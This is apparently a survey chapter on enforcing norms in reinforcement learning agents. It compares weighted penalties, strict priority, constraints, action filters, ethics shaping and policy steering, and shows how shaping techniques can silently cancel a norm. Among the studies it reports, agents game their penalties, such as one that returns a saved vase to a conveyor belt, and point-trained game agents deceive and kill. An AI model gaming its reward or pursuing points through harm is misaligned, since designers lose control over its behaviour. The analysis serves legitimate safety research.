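The framework uses three reward functions instead of one. R₀ is the task reward, R_N is negative when the agent violates a norm and zero otherwise, and R_E is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise. Keeping R_N and R_E separate is meant to stop an agent from collecting praise while disregarding prohibitions. Each policy has three expected totals, V₀, V_N and V_E. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher V_N or a higher V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also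 has the highest V₀ of all the ethical policies. In the garden, where there is only a prohibition, standing still is ethical with a task return of 0, and walking round is ethical-optimal with 8.1.

The agent learns from a single sum, R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w is large enough to make every optimal policy for this sum ethical-optimal. Whenever an unethical policy is optimal at the current weight, their proof raises the weight until that policy is worse than an ethical one. Raising it enough to rule out the unethical policy that needs the largest increase rules out all the others too.

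The authors connect the condition that an ethical policy exists with the principle "ought implies can". This condition can fail. Suppose the robot also earned praise for picking up litter, and the litter lay in the middle of the flowerbed. No policy could then have both the highest V_N and the highest V_E, so the theorem would not apply.

Their worked example is the Public Civility Game. Garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal, and the agent can throw it at another agent (a punishment of 10), or take it to a bin (a reward of 10), or get past in some way that does neither. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

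| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Does not throw it at the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

So this game has two critical weights. To stop the throwing, the punishment of 10, multiplied by w, has to offset a task gain of 2.4, which puts the first threshold at 2.4/10 = 0.24. Taking the garbage to the bin lowers the agent's task value by a further 1.68 and earns 2.4 in praise, which puts the second at 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. The paper suggests a weight of 0.71, just above the second threshold, and reports that an agent trained with Q-learning in such an environment takes the garbage to the bin.

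They find these thresholds with an algorithm that computes every policy that is optimal for some weight. It takes more computation than solving the task once, and it adapts a form of value iteration that needs the transition probabilities. Neither is an obstacle in a small grid. But the calculation also gives the designer the ethical-optimal policy before the agent has learned anything, and a designer who can't do it has to guess the weight.

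Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses nearly the same definitions with a single penalty. The agent receives it whenever a theorem prover derives from a written set of norms that the agent's action is forbidden. Neufeld proves that the size of this penalty has no effect on which policies count as ethical. If every violation costs 100 instead of 1, each policy's norm total is a hundred times larger, so the ranking stays the same. There is still a critical weight when task and norm values are summed. The weight multiplies the penalty, so a penalty of 1 with a weight of 2 has the same effect as a penalty of 2 with a weight of 1, and their product has to be large enough.

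### Weighted sums, strict priority and constraints

To make an agent follow a norm, a designer can add N to R, but can also keep the two signals separate. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping them separate because this makes the trade-offs between values explicit and allows a minimum threshold for each value.

Strict priority is the simplest way to use separate signals. Alcaraz has the taxi learn one set of action values for the task and another for the norms. The taxi first discards every action whose norm value is below the best available, then takes the remaining action with the highest task value. The first step eliminates stopping and driving at 70 km/h, and the second selects 50 km/h over 30 km/h. The designer doesn't need to know that the critical weight is 40. Neufeld uses a version with a threshold on the norm value and proves that setting the threshold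 to zero gives an ethical-optimal policy whenever an ethical policy exists.

The drawback of strict priority is that any difference in norm value outweighs any difference in task value. An agent's estimates are never exact, and Alcaraz points out that strict priority may reject an action because its estimate is 0.998 when another's is 0.999. He therefore adds a tolerance δ, so that the first step keeps every action within δ of the best norm value. In his example with three actions, strict priority picks the fully compliant action, which has a task value of 10. With δ = 0.3, the agent also keeps the action with norm value −0.2 and chooses it for its task value of 15. Somebody again has to set this number, which determines how much risk of a violation the agent may take.

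A potential-based norm term fails even when it is kept separate from the task reward. Suppose the designer used the shaping term from the potential of −2 on the flowerbed as the separate norm signal. Every policy would collect the same discounted total from the start state, −Φ(start) = 0. Since all routes would score equally on the norm, the robot would choose between them by task reward alone and cross the flowerbed.

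A third approach has the agent maximise its task return while keeping its expected number of violations within a budget. Usually, the training program subtracts a penalty λ for each violation, raising λ when the average number of violations is over the budget and lowering it when the average is under. Suppose the gardener can tolerate trampling on half of the robot's trips. The best policy within that budget crosses on a random half of the trips and returns 8.55 on average. The robot will mix the two routes only if they have the same return after the penalty, so λ has to settle at the critical weight of 0.9.

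A designer can also block forbidden actions outright, which changes the agent's choices without changing its reward. Neufeld compared blocking with penalties in a small version of Pac-Man. Eating a frightened ghost earned 200 points, but the norms forbade it. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without a filter that removed forbidden actions.

| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
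|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward and norm penalty | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Task reward and norm penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the thresholded priority method gave identical figures, so the table has one row for both. The filter alone stopped the ghost-eating completely but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that depended on moves it could no longer make. Neufeld compares this with a car that reaches a private road, finds it is forbidden, and has to turn back. An agent trained with the penalty plans a route around the road from the start. But agents trained with the penalty alone still ate about one ghost every seven games. With the filter on, the same agents ate one ghost in 1,000 games and scored slightly more, so nearly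 all of the earlier ghost-eating was avoidable, and the agents had not fully learned the policy that the penalty was supposed to make optimal.

Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers rarely compared different ways of building ethics into agents, and generally tested their ethical agents against agents with no ethics. Singh and colleagues compared several methods in the survival game Craftax. In one scenario, the norm forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. An agent without the norm scored 37.05 points and killed at least one creature in 95 per cent of its games. Agents that complied almost completely scored between 5.2 and 6.2 points less, a drop of about 16 per cent, whichever method they used.

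The methods differed in how they spread the violations over games. A weighted sum charges the same for two killings in one game as for one killing in each of two games, so it can't express the rule "at most one per game". Neither can a budget for the average. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another agent with a utility for the whole game, under which task points count only while the number of killings in that game stays within the limit. They then picked agents with similar average scores and looked at about 2,400 games for each:

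| Method | Average score | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one killing within each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget for the average (0.5 per game) | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison uses three training runs per method in a single game environment, and the gap between the first two rows is small. The gap was much larger in a second scenario, about cutting too much wood. The agent with the per-game limit went over by more than one unit of wood in 10 per cent of games, compared with 55 per cent for the agent with an average budget, though one of the training runs in this scenario had collapsed.

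The per-game agent's reward looks surprisingly like shaping. At each step, the agent receives the utility of everything accumulated in the game so far, minus the same quantity one step earlier. This is a difference between two potentials, and with γ = 1 its sum telescopes. Yet it enforces a norm, because the final value stays in the total instead of going to zero, so the killings still count when the game ends. The differences also replace the task reward, whereas a shaping term would be added to it. A telescoping signal leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if its sum is something the agent can't influence.

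### An optimum that the agent may not find

A large enough weight on the normative term guarantees that the optimal policy follows the norm, but a trained agent may not have learned that policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and explicitly states that the agent will behave ethically once it has learned a policy that approximates the optimal one well enough.

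Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, report a case where agents fell far short of that. NormGym is a set of simulated places, such as a café and a clothing store, where a newcomer must complete two goals among other agents who follow an unfamiliar rule. All 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary. One, for example, forbids leaving by the bottom door. The newcomer can physically break the rule, but is then publicly penalised. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the rule.

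The newcomer earns 10 for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. Li and colleagues chose the violation penalty with the optimal policy in mind. A single violation cancels the reward for both goals, while a short cut can save at most 10 in step penalties over a test of 100 steps. Collisions aside, a newcomer that maximises its reward therefore never gains by breaking the rule if a compliant route leads to the same goals. A planning program that knew the rule completed every test without a violation, so such routes existed.

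The benchmark is mainly a test of language models, but Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners on it, from scratch, with a separate agent for each rule. They used two kinds of neural network to estimate the action values, and trained each kind with the penalties and without them. These are the results in the café where the agents had trained:

| Network | Penalties | Task success | Both goals reached with no violation |
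|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties left the agents almost unable to do the task and improved compliance very little. Each percentage comes from 150 test runs, so the improvement in the last column is two more successful runs for one network and six for the other. With only one training run per rule, that improvement could be chance.

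The agents with penalties spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting, and in roughly a fifth of the tests they only waited. Li and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the low task success, and the reward values are consistent with it. An agent that waits through a whole test loses 10 in total, half the penalty for one violation, so an agent that has not yet found the compliant route does better by standing still than by exploring. Waiting is still far from optimal, since an agent that reached both goals in 30 compliant steps would collect 20 − 3 = 17 before discounting. The penalty made compliant behaviour optimal, but it also made agents risk large penalties while searching for that behaviour.

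The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the norm penalty, because it compared agents penalized for both violations and collisions with agents penalized for neither. In a crowded café, an agent might stand still to avoid bumping into people as much as to avoid breaking a rule.

The kind of rule made a large difference. With penalties, the two networks reached both goals without a violation in 33.3 and 44.4 per cent of tests when the rule only concerned which places the newcomer could enter, such as a rule against walking on a flowerbed. They never did so when the rule concerned the timing or direction of movement, or how to queue.

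To help the learners, Li and colleagues also tried keeping both penalties and adding a progress reward of 6 for each move towards the current goal and −6 for each move away from it. Task success rose from 10.7 to 39.0 per cent for the fully connected network and from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent for the convolutional one. The share of tests in which the learner reached both goals without a violation rose from 8.0 to 8.7 per cent for the fully connected network and fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent for the convolutional one. As they point out, this progress reward is not discounted potential-based shaping, so it may itself have changed which policy was best.

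## Ethical signals treated as learning aids

The learners in NormGym received a norm penalty and a progress reward as separate terms, so the two were easy to tell apart. Other researchers present an ethical term as a kind of learning aid. For example, *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) briefly discusses normative reinforcement learning, the training of agents to behave in ways that people find acceptable. It describes reward shaping as a method for finding the optimal policy more quickly, and two sentences later counts it among the foundations of the normative field. But if the optimal policy tramples flowers, an agent that finds it sooner will still trample them.

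Researchers often fade out an exploration bonus or convert it into a form that can't change the optimal policy, and they judge it by the task score. These practices make sense for a learning aid, but applying them to a normative reward works against the norm.

### Ethics shaping

The phrase "ethics shaping" comes from Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted the designer of, say, a supermarket robot to write a reward only for fetching the shopping, without listing every lost child or wet floor the robot might meet. The robot would learn ethical behaviour from recordings of people. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the person is trying to do, so the recordings could show people jogging or wandering about instead of doing the robot's task.

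The paper's background section introduces reward shaping as a way to speed up learning by including prior knowledge. The next section uses the same sum, R + F, to stop the agent from hurting people. The reference list does not include the 1999 paper with the policy invariance theorem.

The method first estimates a human policy from the recordings, which gives the probability that a person takes each action in each state. It then turns the agent's current action values into probabilities as well, with higher values getting higher probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two policies are in a state:

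D = Σ P_agent(a) × ln(P_agent(a) / P_human(a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. D is zero when the policies agree. The added term for taking action a is D multiplied by a constant, with a sign that depends on the case:

| How people act in this state | How the agent compares | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| They almost never take action a | More likely than people to take it | −c₁D |
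| They nearly always take action a | Less likely than people to take it | +c₂D |
| Anything else | | 0 |

The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always", so the formula identifies a wrong action by how rarely people do it. It would also penalise walking backwards, which people rarely do. Wu and Lin require recordings of people with diverse goals so that habits tied to one goal average out, but habits that people share regardless of their goals would remain.

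The theorem does not cover this term, because the term depends on the action and the agent's current policy as well as on the two states of a move. The term can be −3 for a step early in training and almost zero for the same step later. Devlin and Kudenko's extension allows potentials that change over time, but only if the potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, and the ethics term is never subtracted. The necessity half of the theorem applies only to a fixed F, so it doesn't settle the matter either, and the term's effect has to be worked out directly.

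Suppose people cross the flowerbed one time in twenty, and the designer uses only the penalty. If the robot is certain to cross, D is 3.00. If it is equally likely to take either route, D is 0.83, and if it crosses one time in ten, D is 0.02. The penalty is zero when the robot crosses as rarely as people do.

The robot can't settle at that point, however. With no penalty, crossing is worth 9 again, so its estimate rises and the penalty returns. The estimates settle where these two effects balance. When both routes have the same estimate, the robot is equally likely to take either, so the penalty is 0.83 × c₁. The path ends up with the higher estimate if this penalty exceeds 0.9, the advantage of crossing, which requires a c₁ above about 1.08. With a smaller c₁, the bed keeps the higher estimate, and a robot that picks the best-looking route goes on trampling it. The ethics term therefore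 has a critical weight, as a plain penalty does, although the term's size depends on what the agent has learned so far.

### Babies, cats and traffic

Wu and Lin tested the term in three simulations. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and has to reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any move that doesn't reach it. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square and hurts a quiet baby by moving onto its square, but neither effect changes the task reward.

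The shortest routes take 18 moves, nine in each of two directions. The moves can come in any order, so there are 48,620 such routes. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more, and the learning curve for the task barely changed. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from. Those people only responded to babies next to them, whereas the robot's estimates for earlier steps included the reward for comforting a baby later, so it could plan ahead.

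An unchanged learning curve might look like evidence of policy invariance. But the task reward is indifferent between the 48,620 routes, including those that run over quiet babies, and a potential-based term would leave every one of them optimal. The norm can do much of its work by choosing among these ties. It makes the set of optimal policies smaller, which policy invariance forbids, and it can do so without costing a single move. (Comforting all five crying babies might still require a detour, depending on where they are.)

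In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car earns 0.5 for driving straight and loses 20 for a collision, and injured cats sometimes lie in the lanes. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant difference in task reward or collisions. *Driving and Rescuing* replaces the cats with confused elderly people, whom the car rescues by driving through their position. The car has less choice here because it must be in the person's lane to rescue them, whereas it could avoid a cat in several ways. It rescued many more people with ethics shaping and earned slightly less task reward. Wu and Lin call the loss reasonable because a rescue can require changing lanes, which means missing the reward for driving straight.

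We would expect task reward to drop if the term had changed which policy was best. The drop isn't proof, since an agent that had learned the task less well would also score lower. The rise in rescues makes the first explanation more likely.

All the human data in these experiments were synthetic. In *Grab a Milk*, the "people" were random walkers that followed the two rules about babies with probability 0.95. The experiments therefore show that the term can pass on a norm that is clearly present in the data. They don't test the method's assumption that the formula can extract the norm from recordings of real people's everyday behaviour. Random walkers share no habits apart from the rules, so the data contained almost no other patterns that the formula could have wrongly treated as ethical.

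### Two meanings of "intrinsic reward"

The term "intrinsic reward" also makes it easy to confuse norms with learning aids. Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, explain that psychologists call motivation extrinsic when somebody acts for an outside reward, and intrinsic when they act because the activity itself is enjoyable or interesting. In reinforcement learning, an "intrinsic reward" has usually meant a reward for curiosity, much like an exploration bonus. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe intrinsic rewards as information, separate from the task reward, that encourages exploration.

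*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) also uses the word "intrinsic" for a moral signal. Its "intrinsic normative reward" comes from a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier reads a description of the agent's action and estimates how acceptable it is. The reward is intrinsic in that a model inside the agent produces it, while the environment supplies the task reward.

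The two kinds of intrinsic reward, for exploration and for moral behaviour, should change differently over time. Saglam and Kozat hold that an intrinsic reward for exploration should gradually diminish as the agent repeats an action, so that the agent gets "bored" and tries something else. That makes sense for curiosity, but if a moral reward diminished in the same way, a robot that had walked round the flowerbed a hundred times would have less incentive to keep avoiding it.

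### Fading the term out

Suppose the designer treats the flowerbed penalty as a training aid and fades it out. It starts at 2 and falls by 0.02 after every trip, reaching zero after 100. After 55 trips the penalty is 0.9 and the two routes tie. One trip later, crossing the flowerbed is the better route again, so the penalty no longer enforces the norm even though almost half of it remains. A robot that keeps learning will go back to crossing.

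Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the method that Behboudian and colleagues recommend for arbitrary advice, has this effect by design. The agent learns its action values from the task reward alone and learns the advice values separately. When it chooses an action, it adds the advice value multiplied by a factor ξ, which starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0. If the advice value of stepping onto the flowerbed is −2, the robot compares 9 − 2ξ with 8.1 and walks round only while ξ is above 0.45. The advice never changes the task values, so once the robot has learned them, it switches to crossing the flowerbed without further training.

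Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a two-by-two grid with an "expert" who rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. They faded out this bad advice over five episodes, compared with 50 for good advice, and the agent still found the optimal policy. Measured by the task reward, "keep off the flowers" is also bad advice, because it steers the robot away from the route that earns the most reward. A robot trained with a method built to recover from bad advice will therefore learn to ignore the norm too.

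### Converting the term into a harmless one

Conversion rewrites any added reward, however the designer came up with it, so that it can't change the optimal policy. This can remove a norm from the start, whereas fading removes it after a while.

The conversion proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which Behboudian and colleagues showed can alter the optimum, works by learning a potential for each action. The potential is itself a kind of action value, learned from the advice with its sign reversed. When learning is complete, it satisfies

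Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s', a')

and rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping term that the agent receives is then exactly the advice that the designer started with.

In the garden, the advice is −2 for stepping onto the bed, so that step's potential becomes 2 and its shaping term becomes −2. Crossing then returns 7, and a robot that follows these values walks round. The norm works only because the conversion fails to preserve the optimal policy. With the correction that Behboudian and colleagues derived, the robot adds the potential back before choosing, and it crosses. The uncorrected method would therefore be more useful to someone who wanted to enforce a norm.

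*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two newer methods for curiosity rewards, both of which later subtract the bonuses the agent received. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) subtracts them all on the last move of the episode, scaled up to allow for discounting. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can subtract each bonus sooner, for instance one move after the agent received it. If the bonus is a penalty, subtracting it gives the agent back the reward it lost. The robot would lose 2 on stepping onto the bed and get back 2 / 0.9 = 2.22 on reaching the goal, which is worth 2 at the start, so crossing would return 9 again.

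Forbes and colleagues propose a different method, ADOPS, which estimates the task value and the value of the added rewards separately. It doesn't require every bonus to cancel, and adjusts the added reward only where it would otherwise change which actions are best for the task. An action that is worse for the task must remain worse when the added reward is included.

ADOPS has a perverse effect on a norm. With the penalty of 2 on the bed, crossing returns only 7. The ideal version of ADOPS keeps that penalty and, by its formula, adds a new one of slightly more than 1.1 to the first step onto the path. This lowers the return from walking round to just under 7, so the robot crosses the flowers that the original penalty was meant to protect. If the original penalty had been 0.5, which is too small to protect the flowers, ADOPS would have left the rewards for both routes unchanged.

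Converting curiosity rewards has a good purpose, since an agent can pursue novelty so much that it neglects its task. Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents struggle without an exploration bonus. PBIM never scored a point. The penalty it applies at the end of a long episode can be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, cancelling a bonus received 1,000 moves earlier takes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. GRM scored below an agent with the unconverted bonus. PIES did well at first, then deteriorated as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. All versions of ADOPS beat these earlier methods, and a version that introduced the correction gradually also beat the unconverted bonus.

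These results rank the methods by game score, which is the right measure for a term meant to help an agent play the game. A designer who wants a safe way to add a penalty for harm could easily conclude that ADOPS is the best choice, but it would neutralise the penalty more effectively than the other methods.

### Judging a norm by the task score

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, build this way of judging into training. Because people often choose shaping rewards badly, the method multiplies the shaping reward by a weight for each state and action. A second learning process adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns as much task reward (which they call "true" reward) as possible. The weights therefore preserve useful shaping rewards and suppress useless ones. In some tests, the algorithms even turned harmful shaping rewards into helpful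 ones.

Their survey of related work lists ethics shaping among the newer kinds of reward shaping, so a reader might well try the method on an ethical term. With a flowerbed penalty of 2, the robot earns the highest task reward, 9, whenever the weight on the penalty is below 0.45. The second learning process therefore favours weights below that level. It could even make the weight negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for trampling, and the task reward would still be 9. Measured by task reward, as the method does, the norm is a bad shaping reward.

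Al Nahian and colleagues saw that task reward was the wrong yardstick for their agents. Each agent learned from a differently computed reward, so several could be optimal by their own standards and still behave very differently. The researchers therefore also measured how often the agents chose normative actions. They built three text-based worlds that differ in what good behaviour costs:

- In *Playground World*, an athlete gets ready for a game and can help or annoy the rest of the team. Full marks require no misbehaviour, and helping doesn't reduce the task reward.
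- In *Superhero World*, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is a shorter route than asking questions and persuading the robber to surrender.
- In *Clerk World*, a post office clerk earns reward for stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps a customer or a colleague, one form stops earning anything.

The study compared a plain agent with two that multiplied the task reward by the classifier's judgement of the action. A fourth agent used the judgement to re-rank its possible actions and left the reward unchanged.

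In *Superhero World*, all four agents reached the maximum task reward, so their final scores would not distinguish them, even though the plain agent favoured the violent route and the two with modified rewards almost always took the peaceful one. In *Clerk World*, the plain agent scored highest and helped nobody. The re-ranking agent helped far more than any of the others but reached only about 40 per cent of the best score, and would rank last by task reward.

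The two agents with modified rewards hardly helped anyone in *Clerk World* either. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost task reward. A simpler explanation is that these agents multiply the task reward by the normative score. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero however kind the action is. In *Superhero World*, the peaceful actions also advance the task, so they earn task reward that the classifier's score can multiply.

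The measure of normative behaviour also had a weakness, because the classifier's output depended on how an action was phrased. With one of three sets of descriptions for *Superhero World*, it misclassified some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones. A poor task score therefore doesn't show that a norm is working, and compliance has to be measured directly, with labels that don't come from the agent's training signal.

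### Changing the choice instead of the reward

The re-ranking clerk is an example of policy shaping, which changes the agent's choice of action directly. The policy invariance theorem does not apply here, because policy shaping leaves the reward alone. The task-optimal policy is unchanged, but the agent no longer follows it.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied policy shaping to agents that had already finished training. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games whose choices carry labels for deception, killing and other kinds of harm. The agents had learned only to score points. During play, a separate classifier estimated how likely each available action was to involve a chosen kind of harm, and the program mixed the two sets of probabilities:

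P(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The agent acts as trained at α = 0, and the classifier alone determines its actions at α = 1. Suppose the robot's action values give a 71 per cent chance of crossing the flowerbed and the classifier gives 5 per cent. At α = 0.5, the robot crosses on 38 per cent of its trips, the average of the two.

The table shows averages over ten test games. Points are a percentage of those available, and harm scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. The rows with α show averages over agents that were each steered against one kind of harm, except in the killing column, which shows only the results of steering against killing.

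| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Same, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Same, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |

The last agent, from the original MACHIAVELLI study, was trained with a conscience that subtracted a penalty from the value of any action a classifier judged harmful. This is also policy shaping, but the agent could learn to work around it. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method reduces violations further without retraining, and at α = 1 it does reduce killing much more. But the agent with a conscience kept nearly all of its points, while at α = 0.5 the steered agent lost almost half of its points and committed about as many violations as a random player. For somebody who can retrain the agent, the conscience looks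 like the better choice in these games.

Policy shaping is also easy to reverse. By using the classifiers to steer in the opposite direction, Mujtaba and colleagues could push agents with an artificial conscience back towards harm. For deception, killing and intended harm, violations came close to those of the agent trained only for points. They present this as a useful control in case someone trained an agent on the wrong values. It also means that a steered agent's good behaviour depends on whoever sets α and the direction of steering.

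*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) compared policy shaping with a normative reward on the same agents in text adventure games. It reports that subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action reduced such actions, but far less than policy shaping did, even when both methods had perfect information about which actions were immoral. A penalty of 0.5 may not deter an immoral action that earns more than that, so the result doesn't show that a larger penalty would also have done worse than policy shaping. The paper also notes that the normative reward has the advantage that it can take account of an action's consequences, whereas policy shaping has to judge the action before the agent takes it.

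PIES and the steering method of Mujtaba and colleagues both add a bias to the agent's choice and leave its reward unchanged. PIES reduces the bias to zero, so it is a learning aid. In the MACHIAVELLI experiments, α stays at the value the designer set, so the bias can act as a norm for as long as the agent is in use.

### Harm during training

Like a learning aid, a penalty for harm affects how the agent behaves while it learns. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, which matters most for real machines such as robots. Wu and Lin say that ethics shaping alleviates this problem, since the agent receives penalties throughout training and makes far fewer unethical decisions in total than an agent trained without them.

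In the garden example, a robot that has learned nothing yet steps onto the bed and receives a penalty of 2. If it moves its estimates halfway towards each new result, its estimate for that step falls from 0 to −1, below the estimate of 0 for the path. From then on, it steps onto the bed only when it explores at random. Without the penalty, both estimates would still be 0, so nothing would discourage the robot from stepping onto the bed again.

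If the robot will practise in a garden and then work in a gravel yard, the designer may want to protect the flowers only during training, and could reasonably drop the penalty afterwards. Even during training, the penalty protects the flowers only after the first mistake, because the robot learns of the penalty by incurring it. To prevent the first mistake as well, the designer would have to intervene in the robot's choice of action.

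## When a normative term acts as shaping

Fading out or converting a penalty disables a norm that used to work. A designer can also write a norm that never changes which behaviour is optimal. This mistake is hard to spot in the training records because the robot still receives a negative number when it does harm, and in some environments it behaves well anyway.

### A reward for improvement

Suppose a robot works near a vase on a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A harm score is 0 while the vase is whole and 1 once it is broken. The simplest norm subtracts the current harm score from the robot's reward at every step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar penalty, subtracting a weight β times the difference between the current state and a baseline state at each step.

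Repeating a penalty at every step can backfire. In one simulation, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Suppose the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted. The vase ends up broken in that state, so the penalty applies at every step after the agent saves it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

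A designer has good reason to penalize harm only once, when it happens. Krakovna and colleagues do this by comparing each new state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on that step. After the agent breaks a vase, for example, the vase is broken in both states on later steps, so the agent is not penalized for it again.

Another way is to reward improvement, by setting the robot's reward to the old harm score minus the new one. A careful designer may remember the bicycle agent that rode in loops to collect progress rewards, and multiply the new score by γ, in line with the theorem. The reward is then (old harm) − γ × (new harm), which is potential-based shaping with minus the harm score as the potential. The designer may not notice, because they chose a harm score without calling it a potential.

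The table shows what a vase broken on the first move costs under each rule.

| Rule | When the vase breaks | Each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the harm score at every step | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Charge once for the breakage | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward the discounted improvement | −0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot loses 0.9 when it breaks the vase, then gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on every step that the vase stays broken. The discounted value of those gains is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so they cancel the penalty as in the flowerbed example, but spread over many steps. Anyone who checks the reward when the vase breaks will see a penalty and could easily overlook the later gains of 0.1.

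The term doesn't even encourage repairs. Mending the vase earns 1 immediately, and leaving it broken earns 0.1 per step forever, which also adds up to 1 after discounting.

### Comfort and safety in a potential

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, put requirements such as safety and comfort into a potential. One of their tasks is to drive a simulated race car round a track, with a base reward of 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise. The car must also avoid the walls, which they class as a safety requirement, and meet five comfort requirements: stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and control the car smoothly.

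The potential ranks these requirements by multiplying the progress score by the safety score, and each comfort score by both, then adding these products to the safety score. Safety scores 1 or 0, and progress scores the fraction of the lap completed. A car that has driven 40 per cent of the lap without crashing has a potential of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.4 if it meets all five comfort requirements, and 1.4 if it fails them completely. After a crash, the potential is 0. At each step, the car receives the change in potential on top of the base reward.

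Berducci and colleagues then apply the theorem of Ng and colleagues to show that an optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the base reward. They present this as an advantage, which it would be if the added reward were only meant to aid learning. But it also means that if a jerky lap is optimal under the base reward, it remains optimal after the comfort requirements are added.

Even so, the cars drove differently when the researchers included the comfort requirements. They stayed below the maximum speed 99 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, and drove smoothly 70 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. But they stayed above the minimum speed 48 per cent of the time, down from 89 per cent. How could a term that preserves the optimal policy change how the cars drove?

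One explanation is that, without discounting, every completed lap earns a reward of 1, whether jerky or smooth, so the potential can influence which kind the agent learns. Another is that the guarantee may not have held in training. Berducci and colleagues proved it for an undiscounted task but trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and their formula does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The cancellation was therefore incomplete, and comfort could have affected which policy was best. The published results can't separate these explanations, but the guarantee doesn't explain the improvement in comfort in either case.

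*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same shaping method but moves safety from the potential to a constraint, leaving comfort in the potential. Policies that violate the constraint are excluded regardless of their reward, and the shaping preserves the optimal policy among the rest.

A potential-based norm can still affect an agent's behaviour. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) use a potential-based measure of the agent's impact on its environment. They keep this measure separate from the task reward, and the agent chooses actions using methods based on priority ordering. As with the flowerbed potential kept as a separate signal, a measure that cancelled completely could not influence the agent's final choice, so part of it must remain.

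### A fine or a prohibition

A plain penalty can also leave the best behaviour unchanged if its weight is below the critical value. With the flowerbed penalty at 0.5, crossing still scores 8.5 against 8.1 for the alternative, so the best plan is still to trample the flowers.

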